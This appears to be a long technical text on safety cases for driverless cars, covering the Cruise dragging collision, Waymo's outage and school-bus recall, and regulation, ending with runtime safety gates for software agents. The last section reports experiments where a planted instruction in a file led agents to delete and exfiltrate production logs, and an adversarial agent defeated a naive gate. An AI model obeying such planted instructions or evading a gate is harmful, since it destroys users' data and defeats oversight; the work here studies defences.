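Developers must also choose among several ways to stop. Cruise, the robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, ranked its car's malfunctions in five levels, according to an investigation report it released (Cruise, 2024). At the third level, the car could pull over to a safe place at the side of the road. At the fourth, it slowed gradually and steered out of places such as intersections. At the fifth, after a total loss of its main driving system, it stopped quickly in its lane. The ranking is based on what the car can still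 do, but the safest way to stop also depends on whether people are near or under the car.

### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

At about 9:29 p.m., a Cruise robotaxi without passengers and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A pedestrian was crossing against her signal on the far side of the intersection. She had passed through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her. The times below come from Koopman's merged timeline and from the engineering firm Exponent's analysis in the investigation report.

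| Seconds from the robotaxi's first contact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian in full view of the robotaxi's cameras. The robotaxi is doing 17.6 mph. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi is about 21.5 feet from the point where it will hit her. |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi starts to brake and steer, at 19.1 mph. |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel then runs over her. |
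| 1.78 | It comes to a stop with her underneath. |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over. |
| 5.8 | Its software registers abnormal wheel rotation and begins another stop. |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. |

The robotaxi had tracked the pedestrian correctly for more than half a minute. Its software compared her predicted path and the Nissan's with the robotaxi's planned path, but did not check whether the pedestrian and the Nissan might collide. After the Nissan hit her, the software recognized her only intermittently. The robotaxi braked because it detected occupied space ahead.

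An error in the pedestrian's tracked position caused the second movement, not poor classification. Cruise's collision software treated every object other than a vehicle as a vulnerable road user, so recognizing her throughout would not have changed its response. But its last track of her was inaccurate, so it registered an impact to the side of the car. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but for a side impact the software selected a stop in the outermost lane, away from traffic. The car was already in that lane, but the lane's edge was mislabelled on the map, so the software searched for another place to stop.

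After the first stop, the car should have allowed for at least two states. In one, a person had struck its side and was clear of it, so pulling over would free the lane and lower the risk of another crash. In the other, a person was under the car, and any movement would injure her further. Staying still was the only acceptable action in the second state, and it was also safe in the first, apart from the risk of a rear-end collision on a street with a 25 mph limit. The software acted on one diagnosis and did not search for an action that suited both states.

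Better use of the sensors might also have ruled out the harmless state. The left side camera captured the pedestrian's feet and lower legs the whole time, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. A wheel began to spin 3.8 seconds after the impact because her body was resisting the car's movement. Exponent writes that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without investigating.

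Whether the car could have avoided hitting her in the first place is less clear. Exponent calculated that it had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact, and Koopman takes this to mean that it had enough time. But she landed in the lane 0.78 seconds before contact, so the software would have had no time to detect her there. A car that slowed down when it detected the Nissan hitting someone would have had 2.9 seconds. Both analyses are limited, because Exponent was working for Cruise and Koopman had to rely on the published version of Exponent's analysis, which has many redactions.

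In November 2023, Cruise recalled the collision software on 950 vehicles. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the cars were designed to pull over after many collisions and to stay put after others, depending on the location of the impact, its severity and who was involved. Cruise stated that with the update, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. Koopman suggests that the designers might have favoured moving because Cruise had recently faced intense criticism for robotaxis that stopped and blocked traffic.

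### Stopped cars in the San Francisco power outage

That criticism was about a real hazard. On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm this. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Waymo paused its service and told the cars to pull over and park.

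Each stop may have been reasonable for the car that made it. But the outage was a common-cause failure, since one event triggered the same fallback in many cars. A fallback that is safe for one car can be unsafe when a whole fleet uses it at once. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the software and the staff treat every car as independent.

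Koopman told Fortune (2025) that he saw no software failure in the cars. He called the event an "operational management failure" and thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. Waymo has since given its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. This should lead to fewer requests in the next power cut. It would help less in an earthquake, where the roads may have changed. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Koopman's view that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake.

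Waymo does not state in its account how many cars stopped or for how long, so outsiders cannot calculate how often the fallback caused an obstruction.

### The regulator's letter on emergency scenes

On 8 July 2026, the head of NHTSA, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the developers of driverless cars about a pattern of cars interfering with police, firefighters and ambulances. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* describes cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency told developers to focus on fixing this and planned to meet them by the end of the month to hear their solutions.

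In the full letter, NHTSA (2026) calls the inability to detect and respond to emergency scenes a "functional insufficiency", the ISO 21448 term for weaknesses that involve no broken parts. It also rejects the idea that these scenes are rare "edge cases". A developer who accepts this must include fire engines in a city service's operational design domain and in the states for which the fallback must be safe.

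The letter gives no figures and doesn't separate cars that stopped as a fallback from cars that drove to the wrong place, though the difference hardly matters to an ambulance crew. A car can stop safely in an empty street and be blocking an ambulance four minutes later. Because its minimal risk condition can become unsafe while it stands still, the car needs some way to detect the ambulance and move out of its path.

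### Remote assistance as another observation

Developers often rely on people to get a stopped car moving again. Waymo's remote staff give advice and do not steer, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Only a special team in the United States can move a stopped vehicle. An answer from the remote staff is an additional observation that can narrow the car's information set. If they report from the video that a signal is dark, the car can discard every state in which the signal is working.

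An answer from remote staff describes the scene when the camera recorded it. Particle News, a news aggregator, reports that Waymo gave a typical one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. A person probably needs much longer than that to look and decide. If this takes 10 seconds, plus a quarter of a second each way for transmission, a pedestrian walking at 2 m/s could move 21 metres before the answer arrives. Remote staff can therefore help with things that change slowly, such as a dark signal, a closed road or a person lying under the car, but they cannot tell a moving car whether a child is about to step out.

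The staff can also be wrong. Senator Markey's office questioned seven companies in 2026, and all of them said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The office reports that an NTSB investigation of a Waymo incident casts doubt on this. A gate can reject a dangerous manoeuvre that a person suggests. But if a person wrongly reports that the road is clear and the software deletes the states in which it is occupied, the gate can approve a dangerous manoeuvre, because the set of states it checks no longer includes the true one.

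When many cars ask for remote help at once, the delay depends on the number of staff. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Suppose that an outage affects 1,000 cars, all 70 agents work on it, and each request takes half a minute (the 1,000 cars and the half minute are invented figures). The agents can then answer 140 requests a minute. If each car asks once for every ten minutes of driving, about 95 requests arrive per minute and the agents keep up. If each car asks once for every five minutes of driving, the queue grows until the cars still moving send only 140 requests a minute. By then 700 cars are driving and 300 are stopped in their lanes, and each request takes a little over two minutes to be answered instead of about half a minute.

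The answer may not come at all. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the San Francisco power outage also knocked out cellular networks. Without a connection, a stopped car that can move only after a person answers would stay where it is.

### What a fallback must satisfy

The planners for hidden traffic checked the fallback until the car had stopped. The ambulance and the outage show that the check has to continue for as long as the car stands there. If B is the information set when the fallback begins, the requirement is

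x(t) ∈ Safe for every starting state x(0) in B and every t from 0 to t_end,

where x(t) is any state that could follow from x(0) after t seconds of the fallback, and t_end is the time when the car can safely drive on or somebody removes it. A developer who counts on remote staff has to include the case in which they answer late or not at all. For a fleet, x also has to include the other robotaxis that may be stopping for the same reason.

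A collision makes the requirement harder to meet. In the separation theorem, the fallback has to work only if the gate has made no errors up to that point. A crash may result from such an error or from an event the model left out, and in either case the earlier proof no longer covers what the car does next. The information set also needs new states, such as a person under the car, a displaced sensor or damaged brakes. Koopman notes that the Cruise car's own body blocked part of its lidar's view of the pedestrian near the bumper. As with the ground beyond the van, a lack of detections in the blocked area is not evidence that the ground is clear.

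Staying still is usually the best candidate for a common safe action after a collision, but it fails if the car is on fire or standing on a railway line. Every action may then be unsafe in some possible state, and the developer has to weigh probabilities or get another observation quickly. Koopman recommends that a car not move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable road user is known, including anyone who may be underneath, and that it wait briefly for remote staff. In the collision on 2 October 2023, the Cruise car waited a twentieth of a second after it first stopped before moving again, whereas Cruise's staff had video and sound from it about three seconds after that stop, within five seconds of the impact.

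## Building the safety case from these parts

A developer who has worked out the stopping distances, the treatment of hidden ground, the sensor errors and the fallback still has to use them together to show that the car protects people. In the parked-van example, the developer has to defend the claim that the car does not create unreasonable risk to pedestrians hidden by parked vehicles. The figures in the worked argument are illustrative.

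### Goal Structuring Notation

Engineers usually draw a safety argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). In Wagner and Carlan's account, a *goal* is a claim, a *solution* is a piece of evidence, and a *strategy* is the reason narrower claims support a broader one. *Context* boxes specify what the words in a claim refer to, such as which streets count. Other boxes hold assumptions, and a small diamond under a goal means nobody has supported it yet.

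*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) also uses *assurance claim points*, black squares that mark where a reader needs a separate argument for trusting something, such as the completeness of the hazard list. Wagner and Carlan point out that safety arguments are usually inductive, so true premises give the conclusion some support but don't guarantee it, even though a GSN diagram can look like a proof.

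### The argument for hidden pedestrians

Written out as text, the top of the diagram reads:

- **Goal G1.** The car does not create unreasonable risk to pedestrians hidden by parked vehicles.
- **Context C1.** The car drives on residential streets with a 30 km/h limit, with no ice or snow, and keeps two metres away from parked vehicles.
- **Context C2.** "Unreasonable" means more than one collision per million parked vehicles passed.
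- **Strategy S1.** Show that the car can stop short of any pedestrian within stated limits, or get past before she arrives. Then show that pedestrians and cars rarely break those limits, and that the company will find out when they do.

Seven goals support G1.

| Goal | Evidence | Assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **G2, operating domain:** the car drives itself only where C1 holds | Street surveys, tests of ice and snow detection | The car can detect ice before it needs the grip | An icy patch in the shade on a dry day |
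| **G3, visible region:** the planner treats unseen ground as possibly occupied, and the car detects anyone who comes into view within 0.1 seconds | Recorded drives with labelled hidden ground, dummies that emerge in rain and at dusk | The car locates the edge of the parked vehicle correctly | A gap between two vans that the software marks as clear |
| **G4, pedestrian behaviour:** hidden pedestrians come out at no more than 2 m/s | Measured speeds of people stepping out between parked vehicles | The measured streets resemble the streets in the service area | A school at home time, or a child on a scooter |
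| **G5, speed choice:** the car passes every parked vehicle at or below the speed that G3, G4 and G6 allow | A proof of the speed rule, logs from test drives | No other function can override the rule | A command to keep up with traffic that bypasses the check |
| **G6, braking:** the brakes reach 5 m/s² within a further 0.1 seconds | Track tests with worn tyres on wet roads | The road has at least the tested grip | Wet leaves |
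| **G7, fallback:** if a sensor fails or the car hits something, it reaches a safe state and stays safe there | Injected sensor faults, staged collisions with a dummy under the car | Somebody can move the car if it becomes an obstruction | A power cut that stops many cars at once |
| **G8, monitoring:** the company detects a broken assumption in time to act on it | Drills with deliberately altered logs, reviews of past alarms | The logs contain a trace of the event | A pedestrian whom the car never detects |

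G3, G4 and G6 supply the numbers for G5. Let w be the gap between the parked vehicle and the car's path, u the pedestrian's top speed, ρ the total delay and b the braking. The earlier limit for someone who steps out from the side is then

v ≤ 2b(w/u − ρ).

With the values above, the car may drive at 8 m/s, or 29 km/h. The next table shows how far the safe speed falls if one of these values is wrong.

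| True situation | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| Everything as assumed | 8.0 m/s |
| Gap of 1.8 instead of 2 metres | 7.0 m/s |
| Delay of 0.4 instead of 0.2 seconds | 6.0 m/s |
| Braking of 3 instead of 5 m/s² | 4.8 m/s |
| Pedestrian at 3 instead of 2 m/s | 4.7 m/s |
| Wrong delay, braking and pedestrian speed together | 1.6 m/s |

A cloudburst can cause the combination in the last row, because people run for shelter, the road gets slippery, and drops on the lens delay detection. Assumptions, like sensors, can fail from a common cause, so a developer who multiplies three small probabilities will badly underestimate how often all three fail.

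The car will sometimes meet a child who runs faster than G4 allows, so G1 also needs an estimate of how often the car hits such a child. In the earlier invented example, such a child ran out during the car's last second of approach at one van in 750,000. If she runs at 3 m/s and the car is doing 8 m/s, it hits her only if it is between 5.3 and 8 metres from her path when she appears. That range is a third of the distance the car covers in its last second, so it hits such a child at about one van in 2.25 million. The limit in C2 is one in a million, so fast children account for 44 per cent of the permitted risk, leaving 56 per cent for wet leaves, missed detections and everything else.

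All seven supporting goals could be true while G1 is false. The speed formula covers only the front of the car, so a child who runs into its side counts as a success in G5. The developer needs either an eighth supporting goal that covers these collisions or an argument that they are mild enough to leave out.

Even published templates can have gaps like this. In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) work through a safety argument for automated trucks that must not drive in heavy snowfall. Their template had one claim that the truck measures the conditions correctly and another that it recognizes when it has left its operational design domain, but no claim that the truck then responds. They added the missing claim, with evidence that the truck starts its fallback manoeuvre, and they treat the omission as a fault in the template that future projects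 should not repeat.

### Where the published frameworks put perception limits

Developers usually start from an existing framework, and their choice affects where the child beyond the van appears in the argument. SACE splits its top claim into two branches, one arguing that the system is safe inside its defined operating context and the other that it remains safe outside it. The hidden child belongs in the first branch, as a hazardous scenario that the specification for safe operation must address. Fog that the car should not be driving in belongs in the second, which includes a step for showing that the car recognizes the boundary of that context. SACE's companion guide on machine learning covers the accuracy of the trained pedestrian detector, so the evidence for G3 would be split between two documents.

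UL 4600 leaves the structure of the safety case open, and Wagner and Carlan describe it as prompting engineers with questions of the form "Have you considered this?" Their own Open Autonomy framework has three branches, which cover the claims that the organization is trustworthy, that the design is safe, and that the company deals with hazards it discovers in operation. Perception limits appear as failure rates attached to low-level claims, while crashes and near misses are attached to claims near the top. A fault tree connects the two levels by showing how a triggering condition, such as a blocked view, can lead to a collision with a pedestrian.

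The self-driving truck company Aurora sorts its claims under five principles: Proficient, Fail-Safe, Continuously Improving, Resilient and Trustworthy (Beuse and Lieu, 2023, *Assurance Through Safety Cases*). "Proficient" covers normal driving with everything working as intended, which includes the case of the child beyond the van, and "Fail-Safe" covers a damaged sensor. These two principles divide cases roughly as ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 do, so a worn lidar in fog can fall between the principles too.

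Aurora also tailors the argument to how it uses the vehicle. When a trained operator sits in the cab, the case relies on claims about hiring, training and monitoring that person. Without an operator, claims about the truck's own fallback replace them. Evidence that supported the first case may not support the second, because the operator kept some near misses from becoming crashes.

Loba and colleagues focus more on when the argument gets written. In their requirement-based approach, engineers start with a general template and revise it throughout development, filling in placeholders, removing parts that don't apply and adding what is missing. In their experience, the car industry usually assembles the argument at the end from whatever documents exist, which tends to produce an argument built around the available evidence. They cite the official review of the fire that destroyed Nimrod XV230,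 a British military aircraft, as an example of how badly this can end. For the van, a team that wrote G4 first would discover early that nobody had measured how fast children step out. If the team instead built its argument around a million hours of motorway data, it might never write G4.

### How much driving a low failure rate needs

Suppose that failures arrive at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of driving t hours without one is e^(−λt). If the true rate is λ or higher, a clean record of t hours has a probability of at most 5 per cent when

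e^(−λt) ≤ 0.05, or t ≥ ln 20 ÷ λ ≈ 3/λ.

If a fleet drives 3/λ hours without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below λ per hour. To show that it matches the human rate Weast gave, one injury crash in 50,000 hours, the fleet must drive 150,000 hours without such a crash. Showing a rate of one in 10 million hours takes 30 million hours. A fleet of 3,000 cars driving ten hours a day would need 1,000 days to cover that, and a software update may restart the count.

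A single failure during the test raises the required test time to about 4.7/λ hours, and two raise it to 6.3/λ. Even a car that meets the target can easily fail the test. If its true failure rate is half of λ, it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 3/λ hours without a failure. At a tenth of λ, it still fails about one time in four.

No developer can collect 30 million hours before putting cars on the road. Wagner and Carlan accept this and argue for deploying on a reasonable expectation of low risk, supported by testing, careful engineering, a sound safety culture and monitoring after release. This is probably the only way to deploy such a car, but it exposes the public to the risk while the company gathers the evidence that would confirm the risk is low. The monitoring therefore has to work from the first day.

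### Why average crash rates hide a rare scene

Figures for all driving combined are the easiest to collect, but they contain very little information about hidden children. A car meets a child who runs out faster than 2 m/s about once in 41 years. If each car drives ten hours a day, that is about once in 150,000 hours, so a fleet meets about 20 such children in 3 million hours.

Suppose one software version hits one in 20 of the running children and a newer version hits one in four. If the older version has 60 injury crashes of all kinds in those 3 million hours, which is Weast's human rate, the newer one has 64. Chance alone would move a total of 60 up or down by about 8, so the overall crash rate would not reveal that the newer version is five times as dangerous to running children. If the newer version also had fewer rear-end collisions, the company could truthfully report that crashes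 had fallen.

The 3/λ rule works for encounters as well as hours. To show that the car hits fewer than one in 20 of these children, it must encounter about 60 of them without hitting any, which takes 9 million hours of ordinary driving. A team on a test track can stage 60 encounters with a moving dummy in a few days. The team must then establish whether the dummy, the van and the lighting are realistic enough, and whether the car would still recognize the dummy in a winter coat.

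### Updating the argument after deployment

Developers give each safety performance indicator a threshold. Wagner and Carlan divide the indicators into lagging ones, such as crashes, and leading ones, such as perception failure rates. Data on leading indicators accumulate much faster. A fleet may need years to record enough collisions beside parked vans, but in a week it can measure how fast thousands of people stepped out from behind them.

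Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, turn such measurements into numbers. They describe confidence in a claim by a belief b, a disbelief d and an uncertainty u that add up to one. With r successes and s failures,

b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2).

One example is software that detects traffic cones. In testing before release, the software found 2,334 cones and missed 106, so belief in the claim about its performance is 95.6 per cent and the uncertainty is below 0.1 per cent. While the car drives, a monitor checks ten camera frames at a time. A frame counts as a violation if the software misses at least half of the cones in it.

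If three frames in one window were violations, adding them to the totals would lower the belief only from 95.6 to 95.5 per cent, because the old test data would outweigh them. Herd and Heinemann therefore add a second step, which moves some of the belief directly to disbelief in proportion to the evidence of violations. Belief drops at once and recovers slowly over later windows without violations.

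This is sensible as an alarm, but after the second step the belief no longer follows from Bayes' rule, so a developer cannot treat a belief of 90 per cent as a 90 per cent probability and compare it with the limit in C2. The method also assumes that successive windows are independent, but a parked lorry can block the same cones for several seconds.

For the van, it is harder to collect the successes and failures. In Herd and Heinemann's scenario, the software probably missed the cones because of occlusion, and the monitor detected this only because the simulator supplied the true positions. A car on a real street cannot count the children it failed to see. At best, it can wait until someone comes into view and trace her path backwards. This reveals a violation of G3 if she must have been standing on ground that the planner had marked as clear, and a violation of G4 if she covered the last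 two metres in less than a second. The method misses any child who turns back before coming into view.

Once an indicator has crossed its threshold, the company has to decide what to change. Loba and colleagues distinguish between recalibrating an assumption or threshold and altering the structure of the argument. If 2.2 m/s turns out to be a common speed for children, the company can put 2.2 into the formula, and the cars will slow down from 8 to about 7.1 m/s. If children keep running into the side of the car, a new number won't help, because the argument lacks a claim covering that case. A company can also abuse recalibration by raising the alarm threshold every time the alarm goes off, which disables the alarm without making the cars any slower.

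### Waymo's school-bus recall

A recall in the United States shows what can happen to a claim after a fix. Drivers there must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, whether or not they can see a child. The rule requires a common safe action, since the bus may hide a child who is about to cross, and the driver only has to recognize the bus.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after reports that Waymo's robotaxis were breaking traffic laws near school buses. Claims Journal reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations. Public schools in Atlanta recorded six more. In one Austin incident, the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025. The remedy was a software update supposed to make the cars slow down and stay stopped, which Waymo said all the affected cars already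 had by mid-November.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced a recall query into whether that remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents it is reviewing happened after the date Waymo said the update was complete. The agency has not yet determined their causes.

The incident counts don't show whether the update made violations rarer, because Claims Journal doesn't give the number of bus encounters before or after it. But the claim that the updated cars remain stationary for a school bus covers every encounter, so a single confirmed violation under the stated conditions disproves it.

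Those figures should be far easier to get than figures for hidden children. A school bus is large and brightly lit, and the car's cameras record whether the car stayed stopped. If each of 3,000 cars met one stopped school bus a week, a single week without a violation would show, by the 3/λ rule, that the cars break the law at fewer than one bus in 1,000. To support G8, a company should therefore check every encounter after a fix and publish the number of encounters and failures, rather than leave the counting to schools, as happened in Austin and Atlanta.

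### What regulators require

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum in Geneva adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* describes two votes on identical requirements. One vote added them to a 1958 agreement whose members accept vehicles approved in other member states. The other added them to a 1998 agreement that has no such provision, and the 13 countries that voted in favour included the United States, Canada and China. A forum official expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027.

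Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk, have their safety management audited, record safety-relevant data and monitor the cars continuously after release. They must also show that their test environments, including simulations, are credible, according to UN News (2026). This last requirement is directly relevant to the staged encounters with dummies.

The regulation makes the safety case a legal requirement. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a summary of the draft from May, the manufacturer must present claims, arguments and evidence that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. An approval authority or a designated assessor then reviews the case. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on these documents and on monitoring than on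 fixed tests with pass marks, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records. Whether a car should pass a van at 8 or 3 m/s is therefore argued in the safety case rather than checked against a table, and the outcome depends on how carefully the assessor reads G4.

A European Commission paper from October 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), includes the testing of safety cases and the generation of evidence among the items that need further consideration. The drafting group plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

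Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car must pass a "self-driving test" of whether it can travel safely and legally without anybody monitoring it before it may drive itself. The government will judge this by a Statement of Safety Principles, which must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. According to an article on Mondaq, a named company remains responsible for each authorized car, and giving false or misleading information about its safety is an offence, which is more serious if somebody dies or is seriously injured. In early 2026, many of these provisions were not yet in force, and the government had not published the principles and was still consulting on the detailed rules.

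The US federal government voted for the UN rules but has not yet turned them into domestic law. According to a January 2026 Federal Register notice, countries in the 1998 agreement are expected to start incorporating all or part of such a regulation after adoption. The law firm Hunton (2026) reports that at the end of July, NHTSA instead gave Zoox the first commercial exemption from vehicle standards for a robotaxi. The exemption covers parts of eight standards, on equipment such as wipers, lamps and brakes, and its conditions let the agency adjust what the cars may do as the technology matures. NHTSA also announced then a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for the first performance standards for automated vehicles, and new guidance on subjects including safety management, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash.

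None of the measures in Hunton's summary requires a developer to submit a safety case. NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall after a defect appears, as it did with the school buses, and individual states can require permits. An American company can write an argument like the one for G1, but these measures don't require federal regulators to read it before the cars start operating.

### Who writes and chooses the evidence

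In all these systems, the developer writes the argument, runs most of the tests and decides which results to include. Wagner and Carlan, who worked for a company that helps developers build safety cases, write that regulators often get incomplete and optimistic views of risk.

Selective reporting can make a safety case misleading even if every statement in it is true. A car whose failure rate is exactly λ has a 5 per cent chance of driving 3/λ hours without a failure. If a company runs 20 test campaigns of that length, on slightly different software or routes, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will have no failures. The company then cites that campaign in the safety case as evidence, at 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below λ. The same calculation applies to a planner that keeps proposing actions until the gate admits one.

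One reply is independent assessment. UL 4600 is designed to let different assessors examine a case in the same way, and the UN rules put a public authority or designated assessor in charge of the review. How much this helps depends on what the assessor can see. An assessor who receives only the finished document can find a missing goal, such as one for the child who runs into the side, but cannot find the other 19 campaigns. An assessor can count the campaigns by requiring the company to register each one before it starts, or by choosing the positions of the van and the dummy and keeping them secret until the day of the test.

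The other reply is for companies to disclose their safety arguments. Wagner and Carlan published the first nine levels of their argument template on the grounds that safety should not be a competitive advantage. Beuse and Lieu think every company should openly share its safety case, but they oppose making safety cases mandatory because they think the work would become a box-ticking exercise. Their worry is reasonable, since a company that only wants approval has little reason to look for weak points in its own argument. But when sharing is voluntary, the companies with the weakest evidence have the least reason to share it.

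Both pairs of writers mostly describe the structure of the argument in public. An outsider can learn from a template that Aurora makes a claim about normal driving, but not how often a truck's detector misses a pedestrian at dusk. To check G4, she would need the measured speeds, the streets where they were measured and the number of children who ran faster than the limit.

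## Runtime checks for software agents

A software agent is a language model that acts through tool calls. A tool call is a structured request, such as "delete this file" or "book this flight", which ordinary software carries out. The model receives the result as text, adds it to the *transcript* of everything so far and chooses its next call. Like a car's planner, it can act only on the information it has received, and the same transcript can fit several different situations.

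### Deleting a database that looks like another

Suppose a company has a live database of customers' orders and a test copy. A developer tells an agent to delete the test copy. The agent's connection is labelled "orders", and it sees tables and row counts that match both databases, because the team refreshed the test copy an hour ago. Somebody may have connected it to the live database by mistake.

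| Driving term | For a software agent | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | Facts about files, accounts and services that no tool output has revealed | Which database the connection leads to |
| Observation | The user's request and the tool outputs | The label, tables and row counts |
| Action | A tool call with its arguments | Delete, read, back up or ask |
| Fallback manoeuvre | Stopping and handing over to a person | Leaving both databases alone |

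The information set contains two states, and deletion is not a common safe action because it is safe in only one. Reading an identifier and asking the developer are safe in both, and so is taking a backup, as long as it goes somewhere private with enough space.

Reading an identifier can split the information set, but only if the identifier differs between the databases. The server's address normally differs, but a name stored inside the database may not, because the refresh copied it along with everything else. A backup makes a mistake easier to repair but leaves the information set unchanged. If the agent then deletes the live database, the company still can't take orders until somebody restores it, and any orders placed since the backup are lost. Asking the developer lets the agent use what she knows, but she may be relying on the same label as the agent. "This connection leads to the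 server at this address. Is that the test copy?" is a more useful question than "Are you sure?"

A runtime gate that receives only the matching details can't tell the two deletions apart either.

### Certificates computed from logs

A car's planner can limit what a hidden cyclist might do by assuming a top speed, but there is no such speed for a database. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, take their limits from logs of earlier tasks instead. Their gate, published in October 2026, comes with a certificate, which is an upper limit on the probability that an agent causes irreversible harm within a set number of calls. They build it as follows:

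1. *Reduce the transcript to predicates.* Engineers choose a few true-or-false facts, such as "the agent has permission to write" or "a destructive call has been made". The list of their values is the abstract state s.
2. *Group the tool calls into types.* Deleting a temporary file and deleting a production file can be separate types. One type, HALT, ends the task and hands control to a person, and the gate always permits it.
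3. *List the possible results.* For each state and type of call, engineers list every abstract state that could come next.
4. *Estimate the probabilities.* The software counts how often each result followed in the logs, then forms a set C(s, a) of all the probability distributions that the counts cannot rule out.
5. *Work backwards.* The software computes the highest possible probability of harm with k calls left.
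6. *Remove calls.* It forbids risky calls one at a time until the limit for the whole task is within the chosen budget.

Step 5 uses the formula

V_k(s) = max Σ q(s′) V_{k−1}(s′),

where the maximum runs over all permitted calls a and all distributions q in C(s, a), and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. V is 1 in every harmful state and 0 after HALT. The calculation therefore assumes that the model picks the worst permitted call every time, and that the probabilities are the worst ones compatible with the logs. A company can replace the model without recomputing the certificate, since no model can do worse than that.

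The size of C(s, a) depends on the number n of logged observations. Its distributions differ from the observed frequencies by a total of at most

β = √((2/n) ln((2^m − 2)R/δ)),

adding up the differences over all results. Here m is the number of possible results, R is the number of combinations of state and call with more than one possible result, and δ is the accepted probability that any of the sets is wrong. Suppose deletion has two possible results, R is 20 and δ is 0.05. If the logs contain 10,000 deletions and none did harm, β is about 0.037. Half of that can move from the harmless result to the harmful one, so the limit for one deletion is 1.8 per cent. With only 1,000 deletions it would be 5.8 per cent, and a budget of 5 per cent would rule deletion out.

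If a combination has fewer than n observations, the software allows for every distribution over the listed results. It therefore treats a call that never appears in the logs as certain to cause harm if harm is one of the call's listed results. Engineers have to choose n before they look at the logs, because the logging agent's earlier results influence how often it reaches each state.

Baheri and Wei tested this in a simulated file system, where the agent's task was to change a production file after getting confirmation. An agent could do harm by giving itself access before confirmation and then writing or deleting, or by deleting files elsewhere and then sending data out. The logs came from 4,000 runs of a scripted agent that never did either. A gate that treated the frequencies in these logs as exact certified the risk as zero, but an adversarial agent subject to that gate did harm every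 time. The adversary did no harm under the new gate, which forbade only about 4 per cent of the combinations of state and call.

They then put the same gate in front of the scripted agent and three sizes of the language model Qwen2.5, each at two randomness settings. In about a quarter of the runs, a file contained a planted instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. Without the gate, the share of runs in which an agent did harm ranged from 0 to 84.7 per cent across the seven agents, with 150 runs each. With the gate, no agent did harm in any of the 1,050 runs.

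The gate left the largest model's success rate at 55 per cent. At the less random setting, the middle-sized model's rate rose from 3 to 39 per cent, because when the gate refused its first call, the model went back for the confirmation it had skipped. At the same setting, the smallest model always began with a forbidden call and ended with HALT, and it never completed the task. Letting the models retry did not add risk, because the gate fixes its list of permitted calls in advance, as in the separation theorem.

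### A fact missing from the predicates

The certificate assumes that, given the predicates and the chosen call, the rest of the transcript does not affect the probabilities of what happens next. The predicates therefore have to summarize all the relevant history, as a belief does in a POMDP.

Suppose the database logs come from a careful agent that always reads the server's address and deletes only if the address belongs to the test copy. It has made 10,000 deletions without harm. If one of the predicates is "the address has been read and belongs to the test copy", the software treats deletion with and without this check as separate cases. The gate permits deletion after the check because its limit is 1.8 per cent, and forbids deletion without the check because the logs contain no examples of it.

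Suppose the engineers leave out the predicate that records whether the agent has read the address. The gate then permits deletion whether or not the agent has read it. The company later installs a new model that skips this check. If 30 per cent of such connections lead to the live database, the new model destroys live data in 30 per cent of its deletions, although the certified rate is below 5 per cent. The data and the calculation behind the certificate are correct, but the logged deletions were safe because the old model habitually read the address, which the predicates did not record.

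To correct for such cases, Baheri and Wei add to β a term η, the largest difference that the rest of the transcript can make to the probabilities. In the example, the harmful result has a probability of 0 after the check and 0.3 without it, so η is 0.6. This raises the limit for one deletion to 32 per cent, so the gate blocks the deletion. But an engineer who knew this value of η would already know which predicate was missing.

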